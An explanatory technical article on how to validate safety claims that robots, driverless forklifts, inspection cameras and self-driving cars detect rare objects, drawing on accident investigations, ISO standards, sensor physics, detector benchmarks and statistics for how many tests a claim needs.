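# Validating safety claims about how robots and industrial vision systems handle rare objects

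## What a safety claim about rare objects says

Robots, driverless forklifts and inspection cameras act on the output of a perception system, the sensors and software that turn light, laser or sound measurements into statements about what is present and where. Developers test these systems mostly on everyday things such as standing workers, pallets and ordinary scratches. Safety also depends on objects, postures and lighting conditions that the system seldom or never met in testing. Validating a safety claim about them means collecting enough evidence that the system will overlook them rarely enough for its intended use. The car industry developed most of the methods for this. It is less clear how well they work in factories and warehouses, because sites differ and fewer people have catalogued what happens in them.

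Such a claim can easily go wrong at the first step, describing the failure, as much-repeated reports of one accident show. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a palletising robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, a county in the south of South Korea. The robot stacked boxes of bell peppers on pallets, and the man, who worked for a robotics company, was checking its sensor. Police at first believed that the sensor had recognised him as a box, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Korea Times (2023) carried a similar account from the Yonhap news agency, and *Incident 599* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, still repeats it.

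Within two days the police account had changed. Kim, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death at a vegetable packing plant*, reported for the Associated Press that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a problem with the machine. An anonymous official said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. He flatly denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. The head of investigations at the local police station said the machine simply picks up boxes and has no advanced AI, and that his officers were still checking for defects. Neither police account establishes the cause, and the later one relies heavily on one anonymous official. Whether the robot mistook the man for a box is unproven.

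The two versions call for different tests. If the sensor classified a man as a box, a tester could have measured how often it does so. If the man was holding a box, the sensor was right, and the problem was that the machine reached for any box in range, whether or not a person stood behind it. Testing box detection would not have exposed that. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the Western Australian workplace regulator WorkSafe WA, describes an earlier case in which a machine operator at a fertiliser factory inadvertently activated a light sensor and so started a palletiser's arm, which trapped him against steel rollers. The alert mentions no sensor fault, but it does mention a gap in the perimeter fence wide enough for a person to squeeze through without tripping any safety device.

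### Misses and false alarms

A camera produces a grid of brightness values, and a laser scanner measures the distance in each direction it scans. Software turns these numbers into something a machine can act on. A detector trained on example images might output "person, 3.1 metres ahead, score 0.82", while a safety laser scanner outputs little more than whether something has entered a zone the installer defined around the machine. Either way, somebody has to choose a threshold for reporting an object, which could be a minimum score or the number of scans in a row that must detect something.

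A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report an object that is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an object that is not there. Lowering the detection threshold usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. The two errors have very different consequences around moving machinery. If the system misses a person, the robot keeps moving towards them, whereas a false alarm stops the robot and the site loses some minutes of production.

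That asymmetry is a good rule, but it has exceptions. In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, a narrative by the state's fatality investigators in the online safety library eLCOSH, describes the likely sequence from preliminary data. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets, stuck to the forks and entered the sensors' detection field, which made the vehicle stop and sound an alarm. The man apparently knelt under the raised forks to pull a strip away without first pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle automatically resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him. If this account is right, the stops were not strictly false alarms, since the plastic was there, but they were for a harmless object and regularly drew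 people towards the machine. The sensors then did not detect the man, probably because he was outside their path, as Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) also conclude in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*.

In other systems, the dangerous error is a false positive. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel when its perception software classifies the road as suitable. A false positive allows the driver to let go when the car needs steering. A developer therefore has to identify which error keeps a machine moving when it should stop, or leaves a person unprotected. For systems that detect people and obstacles around machines, that error is nearly always a missed detection.

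Inspection systems use the same kind of sensors to find defects in products. A miss means that a defective part reaches the customer, and a false alarm means that a good part is scrapped or re-checked. The danger from a miss depends on the part. A hairline crack in a brake component may kill someone months later, while a scuffed bottle cap is only a cosmetic flaw. An encounter is one occasion on which the system must detect something to prevent harm. Each defective part that moves past the camera is one encounter, as is each person who steps into a robot's path.

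### Three ways to be rare

An object can be rare because the machine seldom meets it in operation. It can also be rare in the training data, the labelled examples from which a developer builds a learned detector. Or it can be an object that no designer, tester or standards committee thought of. People tend to use "rare" for all of these at once, but an object can be rare in one sense and not in another.

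At the bottling plant, plastic strips frequently set off alarms, so workers presumably bent down beside the forks quite often, and a kneeling person was not rare in operation. But kneeling figures would have been scarce in the training data if a developer had trained a camera for that site on pictures of people walking through warehouses. The hazard was also documented, since the manufacturer's manual required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle, and signs on the vehicle warned against standing beneath the forks. A worker in a silvered heat-protection suit is rare in operation but can be common in the data. A warehouse might see one in ten years, but a developer can hire a suit for an afternoon and record thousands of images of it.

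The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) gives an example of an object absent from the list. A system cannot process an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification. Such a sign could stand beside a road that thousands of cars use every day. More training images would help with the kneeling worker, but not with an object that nobody has thought to photograph.

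### A claim that a test could refute

Suppose a manufacturer of warehouse robots wants to make a claim about kneeling people. With numbers invented for the purpose, it might read:

> This claim covers encounters in which an adult kneels in the robot's path in a dry indoor aisle at least 2 metres wide, with at least 100 lux of light, and the robot travels at no more than 1.2 metres per second. In fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these encounters, the perception system fails to report the person before the robot is 1.2 metres away. The tests support the 1-in-1,000 limit with 95% confidence. After a report, the robot stops at least 0.3 metres short of the person and stays still until someone resets it by hand.

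The kneeling adult is the object. The aisle, the light and the speed make up the operational design domain (ODD), which ISO defines for driving automation as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". ISO adds that "designed" means "specified", and that the ODD includes the system's state, such as its speed. The claim does not cover conditions outside the ODD. If one aisle has only 40 lux, the operator has to light it better, keep the robot out, or obtain separate evidence.

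A system can still behave hazardously inside its ODD. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway; the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the misidentification. In the warehouse, it could be low sun through a loading door that washes out the camera image just as someone kneels. The claim above covers this case because it sets no upper limit on the light, so tests that never included low sun would support it poorly.

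The limit on misses needs a distance because a late report can be as bad as none. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, it travels 0.36 metres at full speed before braking, and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another 0.48 metres. If the system reports an object at 1.2 metres, the robot therefore stops 0.36 metres away, slightly more than the promised 0.3 metres. The 95% confidence means that if the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the test procedure would wrongly pass the system at most 5% of the time.

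People most easily leave out the last part, what the machine does after detection. At the bottling plant, the sensors detected the plastic and the vehicle stopped, but it then restarted automatically and killed the man. A robot cell can also restart with a person inside because someone gives the command. In September 2026, at a different factory in Goseong, workers stopped a palletising robot to fix a problem and then restarted it. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reported that nobody had noticed a contractor still inside, arranging products on a pallet. He died four days later, and the police are still investigating. A claim about detection during normal travel would not have covered either restart.

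Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on exposure, that is, on how often the encounters happen. Say a robot finds a kneeling person in its path once every 50 hours. Write λ for the encounters per hour and p for the probability of a miss. The rate of missed encounters is then

h = λ × p = 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 per hour,

or one in 50,000 hours. Twenty robots that each run 5,000 hours a year would together miss about two kneeling people a year. Not every miss injures someone, as people get out of the way, but few safety managers would sign that. If the site tolerates at most one missed encounter in a million hours, p must not exceed 0.000001 / 0.02, which is 1 in 20,000. ISO calls a tolerable level of this kind an acceptance criterion, and it calls the value that a test has to reach, to argue that the criterion is met, a validation target.

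A safety claim cannot treat rare objects one by one and call each of them negligible, because their rates add up. Under the site's criterion, the same arithmetic allows a miss probability of 5% for a single object that turns up once in 50,000 hours. But a site may hold a thousand different objects of that rarity. The robot then meets one of them every 50 hours on average, so the permissible average miss probability falls back to 1 in 20,000.

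"Tested for thousands of hours" is evidence of safety around rare objects only if someone also shows what the system met during those hours. In 5,000 hours, the robot would meet about 100 kneeling people. A system that misses 1 in 100 of them, ten times the claimed limit, has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent encounters without a miss (0.99 to the power of 100). For the object that appears once in 50,000 hours, there is about a 90% chance that the whole test contained no encounter at all. Hours can still be a useful measure, and ISO mentions an endurance run without hazardous behaviour as a possible validation target.

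### Breakdown and limited performance

Engineers had functional safety standards for control systems long before they had learned detectors. Those standards deal chiefly with faults that arise when something breaks or was built wrongly, such as a short circuit in a scanner's output stage or a programming error that freezes the scanner's last measurement. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO 13849-1 applies to the control systems of machinery, and the ISO 26262 series applies to cars.

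A fully working camera can still fail to detect a kneeling worker. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by gaps in the specification or limits of the technology. On the anonymous official's account, Goseong would be a gap in the specification, because the sensor detected the box it was meant to detect. ISO acknowledges that such insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different remedies and because the ISO 26262 series assumes that the function is safe when it works as intended. ISO 21448 applies only to series-production road vehicles, so a warehouse operator can use its ideas but cannot claim to conform to it.

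Functional-safety grading can lead engineers to overlook rare situations. The automotive scheme that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce grades a hazard from A to D according to how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. A life-threatening hazard that drivers can normally control gets grade C if the situation is highly probable. If the probability is very low, the same hazard gets no safety grade and requires only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour and colleagues object that many engineers then drop such components from safety analysis, even though a perception module can miss an object without any hardware or software fault. They illustrate this with an example of hands-off driving, in which they assume that the remaining risk is too high rather than measuring it.

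For machinery, ISO 13849-1 gives each safety function, such as stopping when a person is near, a performance level (PL) from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour and carries requirements for the design, self-diagnosis and software.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, in continuous operation |
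|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to below 0.00001 | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to below 0.000003 | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to below 0.000001 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to below 0.0000001 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

For a PL rating, a dangerous failure is a fault that stops the safety function from doing what its specification requires. For example, a scanner 20 centimetres above the floor sweeps a single horizontal plane, and its maker specifies that it detects a test piece, a standardised object of fixed size and surface, anywhere in that plane. The scanner can meet PL d and always detect the test piece, yet miss the raised forks of another truck because they are at chest height and never cross the plane. This miss does not count against the rating, because the specification only requires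 the scanner to detect objects in the plane.

Even if every component in the invented robot meets PL d, the robot misses 0.00002 encounters per hour, twenty times the highest rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows. The comparison is rough, because a broken scanner stays broken until somebody notices, while a missed encounter lasts only seconds but always involves a person. A second, identical scanner would greatly reduce the risk from breakdowns, since two devices seldom fail in the same hour, but at the same height it would scan the same plane and miss the same forks every time.

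## How perception systems miss uncommon objects

The raised forks in that example never produce a measurement, so later software cannot recover them. Other uncommon objects are measured but lost later. The detector may treat their pixels as background, or find them in one frame and lose them in the next, so a filter discards them as noise. Tracking software, which links detections across frames into moving objects, can also follow an object but predict the wrong path for it. In each case, the machine continues as if its path were clear.

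### What the sensor cannot measure

A laser scanner measures distance by timing the echo of a light pulse. A scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane misses objects entirely above or below that plane, such as raised forks. Aptiv's *How to Address the AMR Perception Gap*, which concerns autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), mentions overhanging objects and open loading bays, where the beam passes over the drop. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* adds low-lying hazards and people who are not upright. Both sources have a commercial slant, since Aptiv sells a combined radar and camera and the Automation World passage presents a rival ultrasonic sensor, but their geometric claims are easy to check.

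With the plane 20 centimetres above the floor, the scanner detects only the four thin legs of a table, and a robot taller than the tabletop will drive into the tabletop. The scanner also misses an arm or leg stretched out on the floor, because it lies below the plane. The chest of an adult lying on their back reaches roughly the height of the plane, so detection can depend on the person's build and on how level the scanner is. A tilt of one degree moves the plane up or down by 17 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres. A higher scanner would detect more tabletops and forks but miss more people on the floor.

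A 3D scanner removes much of this problem by measuring at many vertical angles, but gaps remain between the beams. If neighbouring beams are half a degree apart, the gap between them is almost 9 centimetres at 10 metres, which is wider than the tip of a fork pointing at the sensor. Aptiv reports that laser scanners and cameras both struggle with fork tips and pallet edges. Shih, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments*, note that laser and ultrasonic sensors also often fail to detect small objects near the robot's base. Objects there can include dropped tools, cables and human limbs.

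Even an object squarely in the beam may return too little light. For a matt surface that fills the beam, the returning power P depends on the surface's reflectivity ρ and its distance R:

P ∝ ρ / R²

The receiver needs a minimum power to detect a surface, so its maximum range grows with the square root of the surface's reflectance, ρ. If a scanner can detect a white carton that reflects 80% of the light at up to 30 metres, it can detect a black coat that reflects 2% only up to about 4.7 metres away.

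Scanners miss glass and mirrors for a different reason. A clean pane reflects only about 8% of a beam that hits it square on and lets most of the rest through, so the scanner may measure the distance to the wall behind it. If the beam arrives at a slant, even the small reflected part bounces away from the scanner. A mirror or a polished steel panel deflects nearly all of the light. If the deflected beam hits a box and returns the same way, the scanner times the whole path and places the box somewhere behind the mirror, with nothing where the mirror stands. Aptiv describes similar false distances from shrink-wrapped pallets and glossy epoxy floors, both of which are common in warehouses.

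Dust grains scatter light back to a laser scanner, so a dense cloud can look like a solid object. The cloud also weakens the echo from whatever is behind it. An installer can reduce false alarms by setting the scanner to ignore faint or brief echoes, but the scanner may then miss a black trouser leg, which also gives a faint echo. Cameras have trouble with glare because extra light makes no difference to a pixel that has reached its maximum value, so edges inside an overexposed patch vanish. A stereo camera finds distance by matching the same detail in two images, and a blank wall or a plain dark coat offers very little detail to match. Adding a different kind of sensor can help. For example, dust and glare hardly affect radar, because its waves are much longer than those of light.

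### What a detector learns from few examples

Suppose a set of training images contains 100,000 standing workers and 50 kneeling ones. Training adjusts the detector's neural network to reduce its average error, usually weighting every example equally. A network that gets all 50 kneeling workers wrong has failed on 0.05% of the examples, so training does little to correct it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, object that equal weighting ignores severity, since classifying a person as road is far worse than classifying a bus as a truck. Developers can give rare examples more weight, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that this may make the detector worse at other things.

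Giving rare examples extra weight also adds no variety. The 50 images of kneeling workers may all come from one afternoon with two volunteers in the same orange vest, and the network may then learn to recognize the vest instead of the worker. Backgrounds and nearby objects can mislead it in the same way. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which pasting a guitar onto a picture of a monkey made the detector report a person. A detector that has learned to recognize people mostly from pairs of legs on a clear aisle floor may well give a low score to someone whose upper body is inside a machine.

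A conventional detector also has to choose from a fixed list of classes. Many detectors turn the raw score z of each class into a percentage with the softmax function,

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))],

which makes the percentages for all n classes add up to 100. Say the list is pallet, carton and person, and a worker under a silver rescue blanket gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The detector reports a pallet with 94% confidence. Raw scores of −2, −5 and −6 would give exactly the same 94%, even though every class now fits worse, because only the differences between the scores count. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that nobody should read a softmax value as the probability that the detector is right. Separate monitors can try to flag unfamiliar objects, but a high score is no evidence that the object is familiar.

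Many detectors include a background class, or score each class separately and report nothing if all the scores are low. These detectors can miss an unfamiliar object entirely instead of giving it a wrong label. Careless labelling can cause this. If a thousand training images show ladders that nobody labelled, the training procedure treats every predicted box around a ladder as a false alarm, and the network learns to ignore ladders.

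A wrong label does most harm where the machine's response depends on it. Shih and colleagues propose that a factory robot stop for a hand, a foot or a fallen operator but carry on past nuts, paper and similar debris smaller than 50 millimetres. Their table of responses lists gloves both among the small tools that the robot may ignore and among the safety equipment for which it must stop or turn aside. One of the methods they tested estimates only an object's height, from the shift of a laser stripe on the floor, with a typical error of 17.8 millimetres. A hand lying flat is about 30 millimetres thick, so a robot that used height alone would treat it as debris.

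### How far newer detectors have narrowed the gap

LVIS, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2019, made it possible to measure the effect of rarity. In LVIS, a class is rare if it appears in at most 10 training images, common if it appears in 11 to 100, and frequent if it appears in more than 100. Researchers report accuracy separately for each group. Conventional detectors scored much lower on the rare classes than on the frequent ones.

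The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, meaning that they have the right class and overlap the true box enough. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Both depend on the detection threshold. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes. The strict version averages over required overlaps from 50% to 95%, while mAP@50 requires only 50%.

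Newer detectors can work without a fixed list of objects. An open-vocabulary detector, trained on very large collections of images and text, takes an object's name as text and searches the image for it. A vision-language model such as Google's Gemini answers general questions about images and can also return boxes around objects. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on 100 datasets whose objects seldom appear in such collections. The industrial part has 122 classes and almost 30,000 images. In the table below, GroundingDINO is an open-vocabulary detector and YOLOv8n is a small conventional one.

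| Detector | Examples per class | AP, industrial datasets | AP, all 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| GroundingDINO | none | 10.3 | 15.7 |
| YOLOv8n | 10 | 23.9 | 20.1 |
| GroundingDINO | 10 | 37.5 | 33.3 |

On an older benchmark with more familiar objects, GroundingDINO scored 49.2 without examples. The drop is large, but these scores are not miss rates. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose classes with ambiguous names, acronyms or scientific terms, so a model can find an object and still be marked wrong for misnaming it. A robot that only has to stop doesn't need the name, but an inspection system often does, because a scratch and a crack call for different decisions.

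Ten examples help a great deal, and better methods get more out of them. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 62.3 on the industrial ones, where GroundingDINO with ten examples had scored 37.8. The winner scored 50.1 over all 20 datasets, while YOLOv8n, trained on the full training sets, scored 54.9 over all 100. The best methods using ten examples may therefore now come fairly close to ordinary training on many more. Progress on everyday objects is a poor guide to progress on these datasets. A larger version of YOLOv8 gained about 13 points on COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs, but only 1.5 on Roboflow100-VL.

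More industrial data may help as well. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained on everyday scenes transfer badly to industrial ones. The team assembled over a million samples of 351 kinds of defect. Experts labelled 15% of these in detail, and two existing detectors labelled the rest, which experts checked and corrected. If both detectors overlooked a defect and no expert noticed, the benchmark would treat it as background, and a new detector that also missed it would not lose any marks. As a check, three inspectors re-labelled 6,000 of the machine-labelled images, an average of only about 17 per kind of defect.

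In Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), two general-purpose models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro were also tested without examples. GPT-6.1 Terra reached an mAP@50 of 84.7% and Gemini 4 Argon up to 85.1%. These figures don't show an improvement on the earlier 13.3, because the benchmark used different images and a laxer overlap rule. Overall scores also don't show how well the models detect rare classes. Both models are too slow for a moving robot. GPT-6.1 Terra took about 14 seconds per sample, during which a robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second covers 17 metres, and Gemini 4 Argon took about 24 seconds for its best result.

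The gap has therefore narrowed most for objects that someone has anticipated and photographed about ten times. Even an open-vocabulary detector needs someone to type in an object's name, which nobody will do for an object they haven't anticipated. An operator could type "obstacle" instead, but would have to test how reliably the detector responds to that word.

### Tracking and the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software processed their data. The sequence below comes from its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

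| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
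| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Tracking software needs at least two positions of the same object to calculate its velocity. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, so after each change it had only one position for the woman and could not calculate her velocity. When a class lasted a little longer, the software assumed that an object classed as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. None of these predictions had her walking across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

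Pedestrians were not especially rare there. The city later counted 66 in one day on a stretch of about 150 metres, though the NTSB notes that a musical event nearby probably raised the number. The main gap was in the system's design. A frame-by-frame detection test would have scored the system well, because it tracked an object at her position right up to the crash. To expose the fault, a tester would also have had to check the object's predicted movement.

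The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the lost history mattered. Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At those limits, stopping from 44.6 miles per hour takes about 42 metres. The car was still about 48 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment could have been just enough for the car to stop in time. When the software recognised the danger, little more than 20 metres remained. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also designed the car not to brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable.

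Perception was only part of the failure. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone and didn't look up until about a second before the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes. When the company replayed the sensor data with a new version, the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber produced the result itself, the new version contained other changes, and the replay covered only the case that had prompted the repair.

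### Why misses repeat from frame to frame

When a detector misses a person in one camera frame, the cause is usually still present in the next, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At ten frames a second, a robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second moves 12 centimetres between frames. Over that distance, the worker's silvered suit, the sunlight through the door and the network itself stay the same. Multiplying per-frame miss rates therefore understates the chance of repeated misses. For a detector that misses people in 2% of frames, it gives the chance of ten misses in a row as 0.02 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 10 to the power of 17, which would be correct only if the misses were independent.

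An invented example shows how much this matters. In 99 of 100 encounters the person looks ordinary, and the detector misses 1% of frames. In the remaining encounter the person looks unusual, and it misses 95%. The average is still about 2% of frames. But the chance of missing ten frames in a row is now

0.01 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 6 in 1,000 encounters, and practically all of them involve the unusual-looking person. That is six times the limit in the claim about kneeling people. Sensor blind spots are the extreme case, since a fork above the scanning plane is missing from every frame until the robot or the fork moves.

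Some objects flicker instead, meaning that the network detects them in some frames and misses them in others. Abrecht and colleagues argue that small changes between frames can cause this, but they rely on earlier research and do not measure how often it happens. Flicker becomes dangerous when a filter follows the detector. Suppose the robot reacts only after three detections in a row, a sensible rule against false alarms. If the detector finds an ordinary worker in 95% of frames, independently in each, the filter needs 3.3 frames on average. If it finds an unusual worker in 40% of frames, the filter needs about 24. At ten frames a second that takes 2.4 seconds, during which the robot moves 2.9 metres closer.

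A tester therefore has to count whole encounters rather than individual frames. A thousand frames of one kneeling worker are closer to one test than to a thousand, and they can make a detector look very good or very bad depending on how that encounter went. Such footage can also inflate a score if nearly identical frames end up in both the training set and the test set, which Abrecht and colleagues call leakage.

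### What average scores leave out

Mean average precision (mAP) gives every class the same weight, but it can still hide a failure on a rare one. If a detector scores 95 on nineteen classes and 10 on the twentieth, its mAP is about 91. Rare objects that have no class of their own barely affect the score. In a test set with 2,000 people, of whom 10 are kneeling, a detector that misses every kneeling person loses half a percentage point of recall, and a slightly better result on standing people would more than make up for that loss.

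Average precision also combines results from many detection thresholds, while the robot runs at only one. A kneeling worker detected with a confidence of 0.2 can still contribute to the score, although a robot with its threshold at 0.5 would never react to him. Missing a person 2 metres away usually lowers the score as much as missing one 40 metres away. Ten misses of a tenth of a second each also count the same whether they are spread over ten encounters or happen in a row in front of one person.

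Even a perfect score covers only the classes and images in the test. Shih and colleagues report an mAP@50 of 100% for their image-based detector, which sorts objects into predefined categories. That score doesn't measure how the detector handles objects outside those categories. Abrecht and colleagues call for testing anticipated objects with separate test sets, or slices, and scores that reflect what matters for safety. A slice of kneeling workers would directly measure how often the detector misses them, if it contained enough separate encounters.

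## How many tests a claim about a known rare condition needs

The number of separate encounters needed depends on how much harm a site will tolerate. The calculation therefore starts with a limit on harm and works back to how well the detector must perform. This is possible only for conditions someone has already named, such as a person crouching in the robot's path.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on misses

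For one condition, the exposure λ times the miss probability p gives the rate of missed encounters, as before. A miss injures someone only if nothing else intervenes, such as a bumper switch that stops the robot, so the harm rate has a third factor:

harm rate = λ × p × q,

where q is the probability that nothing else prevents the injury. If the site sets a limit H on the harm rate, the permitted miss probability is

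p ≤ H / (λ × q).

A cautious tester sets q to 1, because few sites have data on it and a person crouching with their back to the robot may not step aside. Automotive developers sometimes estimate a similar factor. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) puts potentially dangerous traffic situations at about 20% of driving. At that share, only about one severe perception error in five can cause an accident, so the permitted rate of such errors is about five times the permitted accident rate.

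With several conditions, the harm rates add up:

λ₁p₁q₁ + λ₂p₂q₂ + … ≤ H.

The conditions must not overlap, or some encounters count twice. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set out this kind of sum for automated cars in *The missing link*. They treat the total as a risk budget and give each hazard a share. Within each hazard, they split the miss rate by circumstances that affect perception, such as weather, light or crowding, and weight each part by how often the circumstance occurs.

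Salay and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in laser scans, produces a result ten times a second. The tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row, and in the worst case five more frames without braking cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55 in one approach. They measured the misses on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from around Karlsruhe.

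| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames with a miss | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on 14 or more misses in an approach | about 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 490 |
| Largest plausible share of all scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The weighted total is about 1 dangerous approach in 10,000, and crowded scenes account for 89% of it. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of the crowded frames than of the ordinary ones, so crowded scenes dominate the total only because 67 crowded frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Recording more crowded streets could remove most of the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

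The total is still far too high for a safety claim. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres, so a car travelling at 40 km/h makes 80 approaches an hour, and the limit allows a crash about every 125 hours. The example only illustrates their method, and they chose several assumptions to be pessimistic. But they also made the optimistic assumption that misses in different frames are independent. They concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed this way, those cars alone would add 1 dangerous approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated total. Measuring p over whole encounters avoids this problem.

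### How many tests without a miss

Suppose a system misses a crouching person with probability p, and a tester stages n independent encounters. The chance that the system gets through all of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be no more than a small error probability δ, so that a system with miss probability p or worse would seldom pass:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

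For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and its logarithm is almost exactly −3, so

n ≈ 3 / p.

Checking that a failure rate is below a limit p takes more than 1/p tests, so 100 tests are too few for a limit of 1 in 100. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proved in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a system right at the limit would pass every one of 1/p tests with a probability of at least 13.5%. For small p, the probability is close to 37%.

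Now take a site where a robot meets a crouching person once in 10,000 hours. The site accepts at most one dangerous miss in a million hours, and the tester assumes that every miss injures someone. The permitted miss probability is

p = 0.000001 / 0.0001 = 0.01.

The claim allows the system to miss up to 1% of these encounters, so 299 independent tests without a miss are enough to support it. Two people could stage that many in a few days. The stricter claim about kneeling people allows at most 1 miss in 1,000 and needs 2,995 such tests.

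A tester has to fix the number of tests and the pass rule before testing starts. A system that misses only 0.1% of crouching people, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 299 tests. If the tester then runs another 299 and reports only those, the 95% confidence no longer holds. A better plan is to allow one miss from the start and run 473 tests. This gives the same confidence, and the system with the 0.1% miss rate passes 92% of the time.

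The number of tests needed grows quickly when many conditions share one limit. If the site has 1,000 conditions, each as common as the crouching person, and the limit is split equally between them, each may contribute one dangerous miss in a billion hours. The permitted miss probability then falls to 1 in 100,000, and each condition needs about 300,000 tests. The total is 300 million tests, which is too many to stage.

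The site needs far fewer tests if it only has to limit total harm. Suppose the tester runs 300 tests in each of the 1,000 conditions and sees no misses. If the 1,000 miss probabilities added up to 0.01 or more, the chance of this result would be at most about 5%. Since the limit on total harm allows a sum of 0.01, these 300,000 tests support the same limit. They don't show that the miss probability in every condition is below 1 in 100,000, because one condition could account for nearly all of the 0.01. That matters if the robot later moves to a site where that condition is common. At two minutes each, 300,000 staged encounters still take 10,000 hours, which is one reason developers use simulations that search for failures.

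### When the exposure figure is wrong

The 299 tests depend on the figure of one encounter in 10,000 hours. The number of tests grows in proportion to the exposure:

| Actual exposure | Permitted miss probability | Tests needed without a miss | Harm rate that 299 clean tests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| once in 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| once in 10,000 hours | 1% | 299 | 1 in 1 million hours |
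| once in 100,000 hours | 10% | 29 | 1 in 10 million hours |

An exposure figure for a rare condition is usually a rough estimate. For example, if a site log records one crouching person in 10,000 hours and such encounters occur at random, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 4.74 encounters per 10,000 hours. At that rate, the permitted miss probability is 0.21%, which takes 1,420 clean tests to demonstrate. The limits on the encounter rate and the miss probability can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence may be only 90%. Keeping it at 95% takes about 2,050 tests, nearly seven times the original number.

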